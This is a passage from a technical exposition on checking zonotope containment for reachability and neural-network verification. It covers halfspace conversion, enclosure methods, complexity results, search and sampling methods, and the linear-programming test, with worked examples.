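Montina (2011), in *Output-sensitive algorithm for generating the flats of a matroid*, states the general rule that each (n−1)-dimensional subspace spanned by some of the generators corresponds to exactly two facets, however many choices of generators span it. His algorithm builds up the subspaces one dimension at a time and keeps only one basis for each. Its running time is proportional to p²n² times the total number of subspaces of every dimension below n. The algorithm helps when many generators are dependent,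 but these subspaces can greatly outnumber the facets.

Sometimes the system's structure makes the conversion manageable. If a ten-dimensional system consists of two uncoupled five-dimensional ones, and each has a reachable set with 25 generators, the combined set has at most 50,600 facets. A general ten-dimensional zonotope with 50 generators can have about five billion. A verifier can find the facets of the combined set by converting the two five-dimensional sets separately.

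Flat zonotopes need special treatment because the algorithm can return a wrong answer for them without warning. A zonotope is flat if its generators do not span the whole space. An example is the segment in the plane with centre zero and the single generator (1, 1). The only normal is (1, −1) and its offset is zero, so the algorithm returns x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and −x1 + x2 ≤ 0. These inequalities describe the entire line x1 = x2 rather than just the segment. If the generators span fewer than n − 1 dimensions, every cross product is zero and the algorithm finds no inequalities.

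The remedy is to express the zonotope in coordinates of the r-dimensional subspace that its generators span, convert it there, and add n − r equations that keep points in the subspace. For the segment, this adds |x1 + x2| ≤ 2. Containment checks often don't need this step, because a flat outer set cannot contain a full-dimensional inner set, and a full-dimensional disturbance set, as in the example, makes every later reachable set full-dimensional too.

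### Measured times and a memory failure

Althoff and colleagues reduced random zonotopes to a small number of generators, converted them to halfspaces, and timed the two steps together in MATLAB on a 3.7 GHz desktop computer. With eight generators in four dimensions (at most 112 facets), this took 0.06 seconds. Ten generators in six dimensions (at most 504 facets) took 1.6 seconds, and twelve in eight dimensions (at most 1,584 facets) took 39 seconds.

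These times are much longer than the arithmetic requires. The last case has 792 normals, and by the count above, computing them takes between three and four million operations, which a computer can do in a small fraction of a second. In eight dimensions, going from ten to twelve generators multiplied the number of facets by 6.6 and the time by 76, although according to the paper's analysis, the time for normals and offsets should be almost proportional to the number of facets. Most of the 39 seconds probably went into overhead in the program, so these times are a poor guide to how fast a better implementation could be.

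Kulmburg and Althoff tested several exact containment checks on random pairs of zonotopes with 2n generators each. One check converts the outer zonotope into inequalities and then tests the inner one against them. The conversion takes up most of the running time. Above ten dimensions, this check produced no results because the computer ran out of its 24 GB of memory. They estimated that it needed ten or more times the available memory, or about 800 GB.

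These figures disagree, since ten times 24 GB is 240 GB and 800 GB is 33 times the available memory. Neither figure matches the size of the result. In 11 dimensions, a zonotope with 22 generators has at most 1,293,292 facets. Each facet takes 12 numbers, so the list fits in 124 MB. With twice as many generators as dimensions, the list first exceeds 24 GB in 15 dimensions, where it needs 37 GB. The program must have filled the memory with intermediate results.

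The experiment therefore shows that this implementation, which relies on the CORA toolbox, could not handle random zonotopes of order 2 beyond ten dimensions. It does not show that their halfspace forms are too large to store, or that exact facet-based checks are limited to ten dimensions. The result also does not apply to zonotopes with many dependent generators, which can have far fewer facets.

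A containment check can compute one normal at a time, run the row test for that facet and the opposite one, discard both, and stop as soon as a row fails. Because it never stores the list, it needs very little memory, and time becomes the limit. At an assumed rate of a million normals per second, a zonotope with 2n generators would take less than a second in 11 dimensions, 36 hours in 20, and almost four years in 25. A better program would handle several more dimensions, but the time would still grow exponentially. Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff, in *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems*, avoid the facets by searching the corners of the inner set or using random methods.

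### Which way an approximation may err

The most effective way to cut the computation a conversion needs is to reduce the number of generators first. In six dimensions, going from 60 generators to 12 lowers the bound on the number of facets from 10.9 million to 1,584. However, reduction changes the set, so the proof may no longer hold, depending on how it uses the set.

When a containment check approximates the sets, the inner set may only be enlarged and the outer set may only be shrunk. If the enlarged inner set lies inside the shrunken outer set, the original inner set also lies inside the original outer set. Shrinking the inner set or enlarging the outer one invalidates the proof. In the example, the smallest box around the outer zonotope is the old safe box ±2. The bounding box of the relaxed set at step 1 lies inside that box but not inside the outer zonotope, because x1 + x2 is 3.075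 at its corner, which is more than the zonotope allows.

Similarly, dropping inequalities from a list enlarges the set they define, so a partial conversion of the outer zonotope cannot prove that the zonotope contains the inner set. It can still disprove containment if the inner set violates one of the inequalities it has produced, because a set that does not fit in an enlargement of the outer zonotope cannot fit in the zonotope itself.

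### Enlarging a reachable set before conversion

The reductions that Althoff and colleagues propose all enlarge the zonotope, which suits their purpose because they convert reachable sets to intersect them with other sets. The reduction that needs the least computation encloses the zonotope in a parallelotope whose edges are parallel to n of the zonotope's generators. A parallelotope has only 2n facets, and converting it takes on the order of n⁵ operations.

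The difficulty is picking the n generators. An exhaustive search took 5 seconds on average for zonotopes with 24 generators in four dimensions. A faster method considers only the n + 8 longest generators, ranks their combinations by the volume they span, and computes the enclosing parallelotope only for the best n + 3 combinations. This took 0.006 seconds and raised the looseness (again the n-th root of the volume ratio) only from 1.269 to 1.297. In eight dimensions with 16 generators, the exhaustive search took over ten minutes and the faster method 1.1 seconds. The looseness there was 1.367, so the volume was about 12 times too large.

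Two methods give a tighter result. The first keeps the longest generators unchanged and encloses only the rest in a parallelotope. The second computes several parallelotopes that each contain the whole zonotope and combines their inequalities, so the intersection contains it too. The table gives averages over 100 random zonotopes. Its last column is the maximum number of inequalities in six dimensions, where the exact form has up to 1,584.

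| Enclosure | 4 dimensions, 24 generators | Time | 6 dimensions, 12 generators | Time | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parallelotope | 1.295 | 0.014 s | 1.266 | 0.023 s | 12 |
| Two parallelotopes, intersected | 1.211 | 0.022 s | 1.164 | 0.036 s | 24 |
| Four parallelotopes, intersected | 1.138 | 0.042 s | 1.096 | 0.074 s | 48 |
| Two generators kept | 1.286 | 0.024 s | 1.198 | 0.080 s | 112 |
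| Four generators kept | 1.261 | 0.073 s | 1.106 | 1.618 s | 504 |

Intersecting parallelotopes works better in both cases. In six dimensions, intersecting four of them gives a slightly tighter enclosure than keeping four generators, takes about a twentieth of the time, and needs a tenth of the inequalities.

The method also worked on a model of six heated rooms, where thermostats switch two heaters. The reachable sets had 60 generators in six dimensions, so exact conversion could have produced over ten million facets. Enclosing one set in a single parallelotope took 0.07 seconds. Using the intersection of two parallelotopes took 0.084 seconds and reduced the enclosure's volume by roughly 40 per cent. The whole reachability computation took 16.3 seconds. How loose the enclosures were is unknown, because computing the volume of the original sets was intractable. A few long generators dominated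 those sets, though, and in tests on random zonotopes, ones of that kind lost less accuracy than others.

Althoff and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on how the zonotope is written. Splitting the longest generator into two halves does not change the set, but the method may no longer select that direction. Merging parallel generators beforehand removes this problem.

### Shrinking an outer set before conversion

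For an outer zonotope, the reduced set must instead lie inside the original. *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* achieves this by adding generators together. Replacing g1 and g2 with g1 + g2 forces their coefficients to be equal, which removes some points from the set and adds none. The method keeps the longest generators and adds each of the others to the one it is most closely aligned with, first reversing its sign if they point in opposite directions. Across 100 random planar zonotopes, reducing five generators to three gave a mean volume ratio of 0.84 by the same n-th-root measure, or about 71 per cent of the area.

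In the outer zonotope of the example, (0.5, −0.5) is equally aligned with both of the longer generators. Adding it to (1.5, 0) gives a parallelogram with generators (2, −0.5) and (0, 1.5) and inequalities |x1| ≤ 2 and |x1 + 4x2| ≤ 6. The largest value of x1 + 4x2 on the relaxed set at step 1 is 5.625, so the set fits and the proof succeeds. Subtracting (0.5, −0.5) from (0, 1.5) instead gives generators (1.5, 0) and (−0.5, 2) and inequalities |x2| ≤ 2 and |4x1 + x2| ≤ 6. The largest value of 4x1 + x2 on the same relaxed set is 7.25, which exceeds 6, so this attempt fails, although both parallelograms have 80 per cent of the original area. A verifier can try several shrunken sets in turn, since containment in any one of them is enough.

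## When containment of one zonotope in another can be decided exactly

A verifier can decide exactly whether one zonotope contains another by converting the outer one into inequalities, but there can be far more inequalities than generators. It can also work with the generators directly and test points of the inner zonotope. An exact answer takes little computation for some pairs of zonotopes, but results from complexity theory make it very unlikely that any exact method is fast for all pairs.

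### Testing a single point

Let the outer zonotope have centre d and generators k1 to kp, the columns of a matrix K. A point y belongs to it if some β with entries between −1 and 1 satisfies Kβ = y − d. When there are more generators than dimensions, many β satisfy this equation, so one looks for the β whose largest absolute entry is as small as possible. Kulmburg and Althoff write this search as a linear program with one extra variable, ω:

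minimise ω subject to Kβ = y − d and −ω ≤ βj ≤ ω for every j.

The point lies in the zonotope exactly when the minimum is at most 1. The program has p + 1 variables, and solving it takes on the order of (p + 1)³ operations.

The outer zonotope in the example has centre zero and generators (1.5, 0), (0, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5). For the point (1, 1), the equations are 1.5β1 + 0.5β3 = 1 and 1.5β2 − 0.5β3 = 1. Adding them gives β1 + β2 = 4/3, so β1 or β2 must be at least 2/3. Since β = (2/3, 2/3, 0) satisfies both equations, the smallest possible value of max |βi| is 2/3. This is below 1, so the point lies inside. For (2, 2), a corner of the old safe box, the minimum doubles to 4/3, which puts the point outside.

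Kulmburg and Althoff prove that this minimum, as a function of y − d, is a norm, which is a measure of length. Doubling a vector doubles its norm, only the zero vector has norm zero, and the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. The last property holds because, if β produces v and γ produces w, then β + γ produces v + w, and the largest entry of β + γ is at most the sum of the largest entries of β and γ. In this norm, the zonotope is the set of points at distance 1 or less from its centre. A point at distance 1.25 lies outside, and enlarging the zonotope about its centre by a factor of 1.25 would put that point on the boundary.

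If the facet inequalities are known, they also give a formula for the norm. In the example, the norm is the largest of |x1|/2, |x2|/2 and |x1 + x2|/3, which again gives 2/3 for (1, 1). The linear program computes the same number without the facet inequalities. If the outer zonotope lies in a lower-dimensional subspace, no β exists for points outside that subspace, and their norm is set to infinity.

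### From one point to the whole inner set

Let d be the centre of the outer zonotope, and let ‖·‖ be the norm whose unit ball is the outer zonotope translated by −d. Let r be the largest value of ‖x − d‖ over all points x in the inner zonotope. The outer zonotope contains the inner one if and only if r ≤ 1. The number r is also the smallest factor by which the outer zonotope must be scaled about its centre to contain the inner one.

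The norm reaches its maximum over the inner set at a corner. A norm is convex, so along any line segment it is largest at one of the two ends. One can therefore start from any point c + β1g1 + … + βmgm and move β1 to either −1 or 1 without lowering the norm, then do the same with β2, and so on until every coefficient is −1 or 1. It is enough to check these 2^m sign combinations.

Containment is only slightly harder to decide when the two zonotopes have different centres, c and d. *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff, 2024) shows that one can add c − d to the inner zonotope's generators and then centre both zonotopes at the origin. This does not change r, because a vector and its negative have the same norm.

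In the example, the relaxed set at step 1 has six generators. Merging the parallel ones leaves (0.75, −0.5), (0.6, 0), (0.375, 0.75) and (0, 0.1). Eight of their 16 sign combinations give corners. Opposite corners have equal norms, so only four need checking.

| Corner | \|x1\|/2 | \|x2\|/2 | \|x1 + x2\|/3 | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.725, 0.35) | 0.8625 | 0.175 | 0.692 | 0.8625 |
| (1.725, 0.15) | 0.8625 | 0.075 | 0.625 | 0.8625 |
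| (0.975, −1.35) | 0.4875 | 0.675 | 0.125 | 0.675 |
| (0.225, 1.35) | 0.1125 | 0.675 | 0.525 | 0.675 |

The largest norm is 0.8625, so the outer zonotope contains the relaxed set. Each row of the table corresponds to a corner of the inner set, and each of the three middle columns corresponds to a pair of parallel edges of the outer set. Therefore, r is also the largest of the column maxima, which are 1.725/2 = 0.8625, 1.35/2 = 0.675 and 2.075/3 = 0.692. These match the values obtained from the converted outer zonotope.

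### Why a fast general method is unlikely

A single point of the inner set that lies outside the outer set disproves containment. Describing the point takes only m signs, and one linear program confirms that its norm exceeds 1. Containment is therefore in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs.

Kulmburg and Althoff prove that zonotope containment is co-NP-complete, so it is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for every case would show that P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. In verification, a "yes" answer proves safety, but few expect every "yes" to have a short proof, since that would make NP and co-NP equal.

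The result concerns the worst case. Many containments have short proofs, and the linear-programming test of *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* often finds one.

The problem is hard because the generator form is so compact. *On the Complexity of Four Polyhedral Set Containment Problems* (Freund and Orlin, 1985) considers nine combinations of sets described by inequalities, by points or as balls. Six of them reduce to linear programming, including the two in which both sets are polytopes described by inequalities or both are polytopes described by points. Two zonotopes stored as generators fit neither case, and rewriting them as inequalities or points can make the input exponentially longer.

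### How the proof works

Kulmburg and Althoff show that a fast containment test would solve a problem known to be NP-hard. The problem is to find R, the largest value of |x1| + … + |xn| on the parallelotope Π defined by |vi·x| ≤ 1 for i = 1 to n.

The proof first relates R to the size of a cube. Let D be the smallest convex set that contains the 2n points v1, −v1, …, vn, −vn. Equivalently, D is the set of all y with x·y ≤ 1 for every x in Π. For a fixed x, the largest value of x·y over all y in the cube of half-width s centered at zero is s(|x1| + … + |xn|). The largest such cube inside D therefore has half-width 1/R.

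D is generally not a zonotope, so the next step is to build a zonotope with one more dimension, the height, that has scaled copies of D as slices. This zonotope is the Minkowski sum of 2n segments, each running from zero to one of the points (vi, α) or (−vi, α), where α is a small positive number. Each point of the zonotope is a weighted sum of these 2n endpoints, with weights between 0 and 1, and its height is α times the sum of the weights. At a height t below α, the weights add up to t/α, which is less than 1, so the upper limit on each weight has no effect and the slice is exactly D scaled by t/α. The bottom of the zonotope is therefore a pyramid with its tip at zero.

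The last step fits a cube around the zonotope's centre, which is at height nα. Kulmburg and Althoff choose α so small that the zonotope is much wider than it is high. The largest cube then touches the boundary in the pyramid at the bottom. If its half-width is s, its lower face is at height nα − s and just fits into the slice there. This gives s = (nα − s)/(αR), and hence

R = (nα − s)/(αs).

For example, for the square with |x1| ≤ 1 and |x2| ≤ 1, R is 2 and D is the diamond |x1| + |x2| ≤ 1. With α = 1/8, the largest cube has half-width 0.2. Its lower face is at height 0.05, where the diamond is scaled by 0.4, and the formula gives (0.25 − 0.2)/(0.125 × 0.2) = 2.

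A fast containment test could find s by trying cubes of different sizes, and s gives R. (The paper also describes the vi as the generators of Π, which is true only in special cases. The argument needs them as the normals in the inequalities.)

In this construction, the inner set is a cube, the two centres coincide, and the outer zonotope has 2n generators in n + 1 dimensions, so its order is below 2, as Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff point out. Enclosing the inner set in a box or reducing the outer zonotope to order 2 therefore does not make the general problem easy.

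### Cases that can be decided quickly

Eisenbrand and colleagues note that most existing containment algorithms are exact, and so need exponential time or restrictive structure. The table lists the structures that make exact containment easier to decide, with the approximate amount of computation for m inner generators, p outer generators and n dimensions. C(p, n−1) is the number of ways to choose n − 1 of the p outer generators.

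| What is small | What to check | Number of checks | Operations per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | corners of the inner set | up to 2^m | (p + 1)³ |
| n | facet pairs of the outer set | up to C(p, n−1) | n⁴ + n(m + p) |
| p | facet pairs of the outer set | up to C(p, n−1) | n⁴ + n(m + p) |
| p = n (parallelotope) | coordinates | n | nm, after one matrix inversion |

Checking the corners of the inner set takes one linear program per corner. In low dimensions there are far fewer corners than sign combinations. The relaxed set at step 5 of the example is planar and has 22 generators, so it has over four million sign combinations but at most 44 corners.

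The facet test follows from the row-by-row test. Choose n − 1 linearly independent outer generators and let η be their cross product, which is normal to two opposite facets. The inequalities for these two facets differ only in the sign of η·(c − d), so both hold exactly when

|η·(c − d)| + |η·g1| + … + |η·gm| ≤ |η·k1| + … + |η·kp|.

If the outer zonotope is not flat, it contains the inner one if and only if this inequality holds for every such choice of n − 1 generators. The largest ratio of the left side to the right side is r.

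Kulmburg and Althoff's pseudo-code for this test is misleading. It picks the right signs for each facet, but then computes the norm of the vector of signs instead of the norm of the corner of the inner set that those signs select. Even with this correction, computing the norm is unnecessary, since the two sums already decide containment.

A bound on p also limits the number of facets in every dimension. The outer zonotope is flat when n is larger than p, so only dimensions up to p matter. With ten outer generators, it has at most 252 pairs of facets in any dimension.

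When the outer set is a parallelotope, K is square and invertible, so multiplying x − d by K⁻¹ turns the outer set into the cube with all coordinates between −1 and 1. The inner set becomes a zonotope with centre K⁻¹(c − d) and generators K⁻¹g1 to K⁻¹gm. It fits inside the cube if its half-width plus the absolute value of its centre is at most 1 in each of the n coordinates, which amounts to 2n inequalities.

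The shrunken outer set from the previous section has generators (2, −0.5) and (0, 1.5), so the new coordinates are x1/2 and (x1 + 4x2)/6. The relaxed set has half-widths 0.8625 and 0.9375 in these coordinates, so r = 0.9375.

The number of facet pairs stays manageable when a zonotope has only a few more generators than dimensions. With n + 1 generators in n dimensions, there are at most n(n + 1)/2 facet pairs, which is 210 in 20 dimensions. With n + 2 generators, the number grows as n³. The check becomes difficult when the number of extra generators grows with the dimension.

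In a verification run, every disturbance and every unstable neuron adds generators to the inner set, so m is rarely small. The designer has much more control over the outer set. Storing it as a parallelotope, or with one or two more generators than a parallelotope has, makes the exact check fast for any number of inner generators.

### Run times in the 2021 experiments

Kulmburg and Althoff compared their exact methods on random zonotopes in MATLAB on a laptop. For each combination of dimension and generator counts, they drew 100 pairs. In 50 pairs, the inner set's largest coordinate was a tenth of the outer set's and its centre was slightly shifted, so that containment was likely. In the other 50, the two sets had the same size and centre, and containment was unlikely.

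A third method, tested alongside checking corners and facets, uses a general-purpose optimiser to maximise the norm over the sign combinations. The optimiser evaluates the norm at up to 500 sign combinations and uses the results to estimate where the maximum lies. A norm above 1 disproves containment. If the optimiser finds none, containment remains undecided, although the method would find the true maximum given enough evaluations.

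When both sets had twice as many generators as dimensions, checking the corners already took 120 seconds in six dimensions, while the optimiser took less than 20 seconds in the worst case. Checking the facets ran out of memory above ten dimensions, for the reasons given in the previous section. In a fixed dimension, checking the facets was much faster than the optimiser for small outer sets and slower for large ones. When the number of inner generators was fixed, run times grew only linearly with the number of outer generators.

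The time taken to check the corners reflects the implementation more than the method. Twelve generators have 4,096 sign combinations, so each combination took about 30 milliseconds or more, which is long for a linear program with 13 variables. A faster implementation would handle a few more generators, but each additional generator still doubles the number of combinations.

Kulmburg and Althoff also timed the linear-programming test and found it faster than the optimiser when the inner set was contained, and slower when it was not. They recommend running the two in parallel, since the linear-programming test can only prove containment and the optimiser can only disprove it. If neither succeeds, the optimiser can continue with a larger limit. The pairs most likely to remain undecided are contained pairs that the linear-programming test fails to confirm, because the optimiser has no outside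 point to find.

### Searching the corners in a better order

A later method by Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff is exact and often avoids checking most of the corners. It fixes the signs of the inner zonotope's generators one at a time, starting with those of largest norm, and organises the choices as a binary tree.

At each branch, the method computes the norm of the partial sum, including the offset c − d. If this norm exceeds 1, containment fails, because the partial sum is a point of the inner set with the remaining coefficients equal to zero. Otherwise, the method adds the norms of the remaining generators to it. No corner further along the branch can have a larger norm than this total, so if the total is at most 1, the method discards the branch.

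In the example, the four merged generators have norms 0.375 for (0.75, −0.5), 0.375 for (0.375, 0.75), 0.3 for (0.6, 0) and 0.05 for (0, 0.1). Their sum is 1.1, which is more than 1, so the search has to start. With the first two generators both positive, the partial sum is (1.125, 0.25), with norm 0.5625. The remaining norms add 0.35, and the total of 0.9125 is below 1, so this branch is finished. With the second sign reversed, the partial sum is (0.375, −1.25), with norm 0.625 and total 0.975, so this branch is finished too. The other two branches are mirror images of these, so the search proves containment without choosing the last two signs.

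Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff compared the search with plain corner enumeration on random pairs of five-dimensional zonotopes with ten generators each. The search was much faster when the inner set was small compared with the outer one, because it could discard branches early. When the inner set was large, both methods soon found a corner outside, and sorting the generators made the search slightly slower. The search takes longest when most corners of the inner set lie close to the boundary of the outer one, and its worst-case running time is still exponential in m.

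The method can handle many generators in favourable cases. For a quadrotor model, it confirmed in 0.84 seconds that a final reachable set with 600 generators lay in the target area. The target was an ellipsoid, whose norm has a simple formula. The same search with an outer zonotope would take longer because computing its norm requires a linear program.

### Random samples

Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff also propose random sampling methods. One picks random signs for the inner generators and computes the norm of the resulting point. Another picks n − 1 outer generators at random and computes the ratio of the two sides of the facet test. Each value is a lower bound on r, so a single value above 1 disproves containment. If no value exceeds 1, the samples may still have missed a violation.

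For a third variant, the paper bounds the probability of a miss. This variant draws points uniformly from the outer set and tests the facet that lies in the direction of each point. With N samples, the largest value found is at least (1 − ε)r with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − (ε/(2 + ε))^n)^N.

Suppose the largest value found is 0.8. If the inner set extended beyond the outer one, r would be above 1, and the samples would have underestimated it by more than ε = 0.2. Keeping the probability of such an error below 1 per cent requires about 740,000 samples in five dimensions and about 119 billion in ten. Even then, the result is statistical evidence, which is not enough for a safety proof.

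The paper uses the same formula for random signs, where it can be badly wrong. Suppose the inner interval runs from −1 to 1, written with 100 generators of length 0.01, and the outer interval runs from −0.9 to 0.9. The inner interval is not contained in the outer one, but a sum of the 100 generators with random signs hardly ever goes beyond ±0.5. After 10,000 samples, the formula with n = 1 would give near certainty of containment. The exponent has to be the number of inner generators, because the random signs are drawn from a space with one dimension per generator.

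In the five-dimensional experiment, sampling 10,000 facets took 93 milliseconds and sampling 10,000 corners took 3,178, while the exact search took 467. There are only 210 ways to choose four of the ten outer generators, so testing each choice once would give the exact answer in about 2 milliseconds at the same speed per facet. Sampling makes sense only when there are too many facets to list, and then it is useful for finding violations.

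### Does a low dimension make the problem easy?

The number of corners or facets grows roughly as the number of generators to the power n − 1, so doubling the generators multiplies the work by about 16 in five dimensions and 512 in ten. An algorithm would scale much better if its running time were some function of the dimension times a fixed power of the input size, such as 2^n times the cube of the number of generators. Problems that have such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. *Open Problem*, a note presented at a learning-theory conference in 2025, asked whether zonotope containment is one of them.

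Zonotope containment is almost certainly not fixed-parameter tractable with respect to the dimension n. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) proves that deciding non-containment is W[1]-hard with respect to n, and W[1]-hard problems are widely believed not to be fixed-parameter tractable. The paper also proves that no algorithm decides non-containment in time ρ(n)·N^o(n), where N is the length of the input in bits and ρ is any function, if the exponential time hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is a standard conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. The exponent of N would therefore have to grow at least in proportion to the dimension. The same bound applies to containment, because an algorithm that decides containment also decides non-containment.

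The proof works through neural networks, using a link from *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025). Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, one output and no constant terms. (The paper counts the output as a layer and calls this a two-layer network.) Each neuron computes max(0, w·x), which is the support function of the line segment from zero to w. The neurons with positive output weights therefore add up to the support function of a zonotope Z⁺. Those with negative weights give the support function of another zonotope, Z⁻, with a minus sign. The size of each output weight simply scales w. The network's output is

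f(x) = ρ⁺(x) − ρ⁻(x),

where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the two support functions.

If Z⁻ contains Z⁺, then ρ⁺ never exceeds ρ⁻ and the output is never positive. If some point of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻, a hyperplane separates that point from Z⁻, and the output is positive when x is the normal of that hyperplane. Checking that such a network never returns a positive number is therefore the same problem as checking whether Z⁻ contains Z⁺.

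The controller in the example is a network of this kind. For u = −ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) with z = 0.5x1 + x2, Z⁺ is the segment from zero to (−0.5, −1) and Z⁻ is the segment from zero to (0.5, 1). Z⁻ does not contain Z⁺, so u is positive for some states, such as (−1, −1). If the sign of the second term is changed, giving u = −ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), Z⁺ is the single point zero and Z⁻ is the segment from (−0.5, −1) to (0.5, 1). This segment contains zero, so u is never positive.

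Froese and colleagues then build a network that solves a hard graph problem, which is to decide whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The network has one input per colour. They label each node with a whole number so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum, so a sum identifies an edge. For each colour, a group of neurons outputs 1 when its input equals the label of a node of that colour, and falls to 0 a short distance from that label. For each pair of colours, another group outputs 1 when the two inputs add up to the sum for an edge.

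All k + k(k − 1)/2 groups can output 1 together only if the graph has the k connected nodes. Otherwise their total stays at least 1 below k + k(k − 1)/2, so subtracting a suitable constant makes the output positive exactly when the nodes exist. Removing the constant terms takes one more input, so the zonotopes have k + 1 dimensions. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the exponent in the running time for the graph problem must grow in proportion to k, so the exponent for containment must grow in proportion to the dimension.

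Enumerating corners or facets is therefore close to the best possible exact method for general zonotopes in how its running time grows with dimension. Froese and colleagues leave open whether the exponent could be smaller by a constant factor, for example n/2 instead of n − 1. In ten dimensions, doubling the number of generators would then multiply the work by 32 instead of 512.

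## Approximate containment tests and how far they can be wrong

Exact containment checks can take exponential time, so verifiers usually start with a faster, incomplete test. The standard one is the linear-programming test, which Sadraddini and Tedrake introduced in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*. It checks whether the generators of the inner zonotope can be written as combinations of the outer zonotope's generators with small enough coefficients.

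### The linear-programming test

Let the inner zonotope have centre c and generators g1 to gm, the columns of G. Let the outer one have centre d and generators k1 to kp, the columns of K. The test looks for a matrix Γ with p rows and m columns, and a vector b with p entries, such that

KΓ = G and Kb = c − d,

and such that every row i satisfies

|γi1| + … + |γim| + |bi| ≤ 1.

Column j of Γ contains the coefficients that express gj in terms of the outer generators. The sum for row i is the total amount of ki that the inner generators and the centre offset use. This total is limited to 1 because the coefficient of ki in the outer zonotope can't exceed 1.

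The proof that success implies containment is short. Every point of the inner zonotope has the form x = c + Gα, with all entries of α between −1 and 1. Therefore

x − d = Gα + (c − d) = K(Γα + b).

The absolute value of entry i of Γα + b is at most the sum of the absolute values in row i, so the entry lies between −1 and 1. These entries are therefore valid coefficients for the outer generators, so x lies in the outer zonotope.

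The condition is therefore sufficient for containment but not necessary. Kulmburg and Althoff's complexity paper mistakenly calls it necessary but not sufficient.

In n dimensions, the program has p(m + 1) unknown coefficients and n(m + 1) equations. Suppose the outer zonotope has p = 50 generators in ten dimensions, so it may have five billion facets, and the inner one has m = 100 generators. If they share the same centre, the test has only 5,000 unknowns and 1,000 equations. Kulmburg and colleagues estimate that solving it takes on the order of (mp)^3.5 operations. This is polynomial, but doubling both m and p multiplies the estimate by 128.

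The inner zonotope's generators and centre appear linearly in the equations, so a larger optimisation problem can treat them as unknowns and include the test as a constraint. The outer zonotope's generators are harder to optimise because they multiply the unknown Γ.

Replacing the limit 1 with a variable and minimising it gives the test's scaling factor, T. The test passes exactly when T ≤ 1. By the same proof, scaling the outer zonotope about its centre by T makes it contain the inner one, so T is at least the exact factor r from the previous section.

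### The running example

The outer zonotope in the example has generators (1.5, 0), (0, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The inner zonotope is the relaxed reachable set at step 1, which has four generators after parallel ones are merged. Both centres are zero, so b is zero. The table gives a suitable Γ, with one column per inner generator.

| Outer generator | (0.75, −0.5) | (0.6, 0) | (0.375, 0.75) | (0, 0.1) | Row sum |
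|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 0.2125 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8625 |
| (0, 1.5) | −0.0458 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0667 | 0.6125 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.8625 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8625 |

In the first column, for instance, 0.2125 × 1.5 + 0.8625 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is the first entry of (0.75, −0.5). The largest row sum is 0.8625, so the test passes. This equals the exact factor, so no other Γ can give a smaller value.

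The coefficients are not unique, and some choices fail. Without the third outer generator, for example, the first row would add up to 1.725/1.5 = 1.15, which is over the limit. The solver has to choose coefficients that keep every outer generator within its limit.

A successful Γ is a certificate that anyone can check by multiplying two matrices and adding up rows, without trusting the solver. Because solvers return rounded numbers, KΓ differs slightly from G. This difference can be treated as a few extra, very short inner generators, which add a little to the row sums.

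### Why a failed test decides nothing

The test uses a single affine rule (linear plus a constant), Γα + b, to choose the outer coefficients for every point of the inner set. Containment requires only that each point has some valid coefficients. The best choice can follow different rules in different parts of the set, so the test may fail even when the inner set is contained.

*Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* gives a three-dimensional example, which Sadraddini and Tedrake found by random search. Both zonotopes have centre zero. The inner generators are

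(5, −4, 4), (−1, −2, −1), (2, 2, −4),

and the outer ones are

(4, −3, 1), (0, 0, −4), (−4, 0, −5), (1, 4, −1), (0, 1, −3).

Applying the facet test from the previous section to all ten pairs of outer generators gives r = 1, so the outer set contains the inner one, which touches the two facets at x2 = 8 and x2 = −8. The approximate test still fails, and according to the paper it passes once the inner set is scaled by 0.9915.

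One can confirm the failure by hand. Choose a vector yj for each inner generator gj, and let Mi be the largest of |ki·y1|, …, |ki·ym|. Since gj = γ1jk1 + … + γpjkp, every Γ whose row sums are at most T satisfies

g1·y1 + … + gm·ym ≤ T(M1 + … + Mp).

Take y1 = (23, −388, 200), y2 = (47, −508, −256) and y3 = (593, 220, −256). The left side is 2,467 + 1,225 + 2,650 = 6,342. The five values of Mi are 1,456, 1,024, 1,092, 1,729 and 988, which add up to 6,289. T is therefore at least 6,342/6,289, or about 1.0084, so no Γ passes. (Solving the program shows that T is exactly this number.)

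Splitting the inner set can prove a containment that the test missed, because each piece can have its own Γ. Halving a single generator g does not help when the two sets have the same centre. Each half has the generator g/2 and a centre offset of g/2 or −g/2, and the test treats the offset like another generator, so the two add up to g again. Halving two generators can help. In the three-dimensional example, halving the first two gives four pieces that all pass the test, which proves the containment. Each further generator that is halved doubles the number of pieces, and repeated halving leads back to checking every corner.

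### When the test is exact

The inequality with the vectors yj also shows where the looseness comes from. From here on, the centre offset counts as one of the m inner generators, which changes neither T nor r. By linear programming duality, T is the maximum of g1·y1 + … + gm·ym over all vectors yj with M1 + … + Mp ≤ 1. This dual program has nm unknown vector entries, compared with pm coefficients in the original.

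The exact factor r comes from the same maximisation with the extra requirement that every yj equals y or −y for a single vector y. With the best signs, the left side becomes |g1·y| + … + |gm·y|, and the sum of the Mi becomes |k1·y| + … + |kp·y|. These are the support functions of the two centred zonotopes in the direction y. Exact containment therefore involves comparing the two sets in one direction at a time, whereas the dual program allows a different direction for each inner generator.

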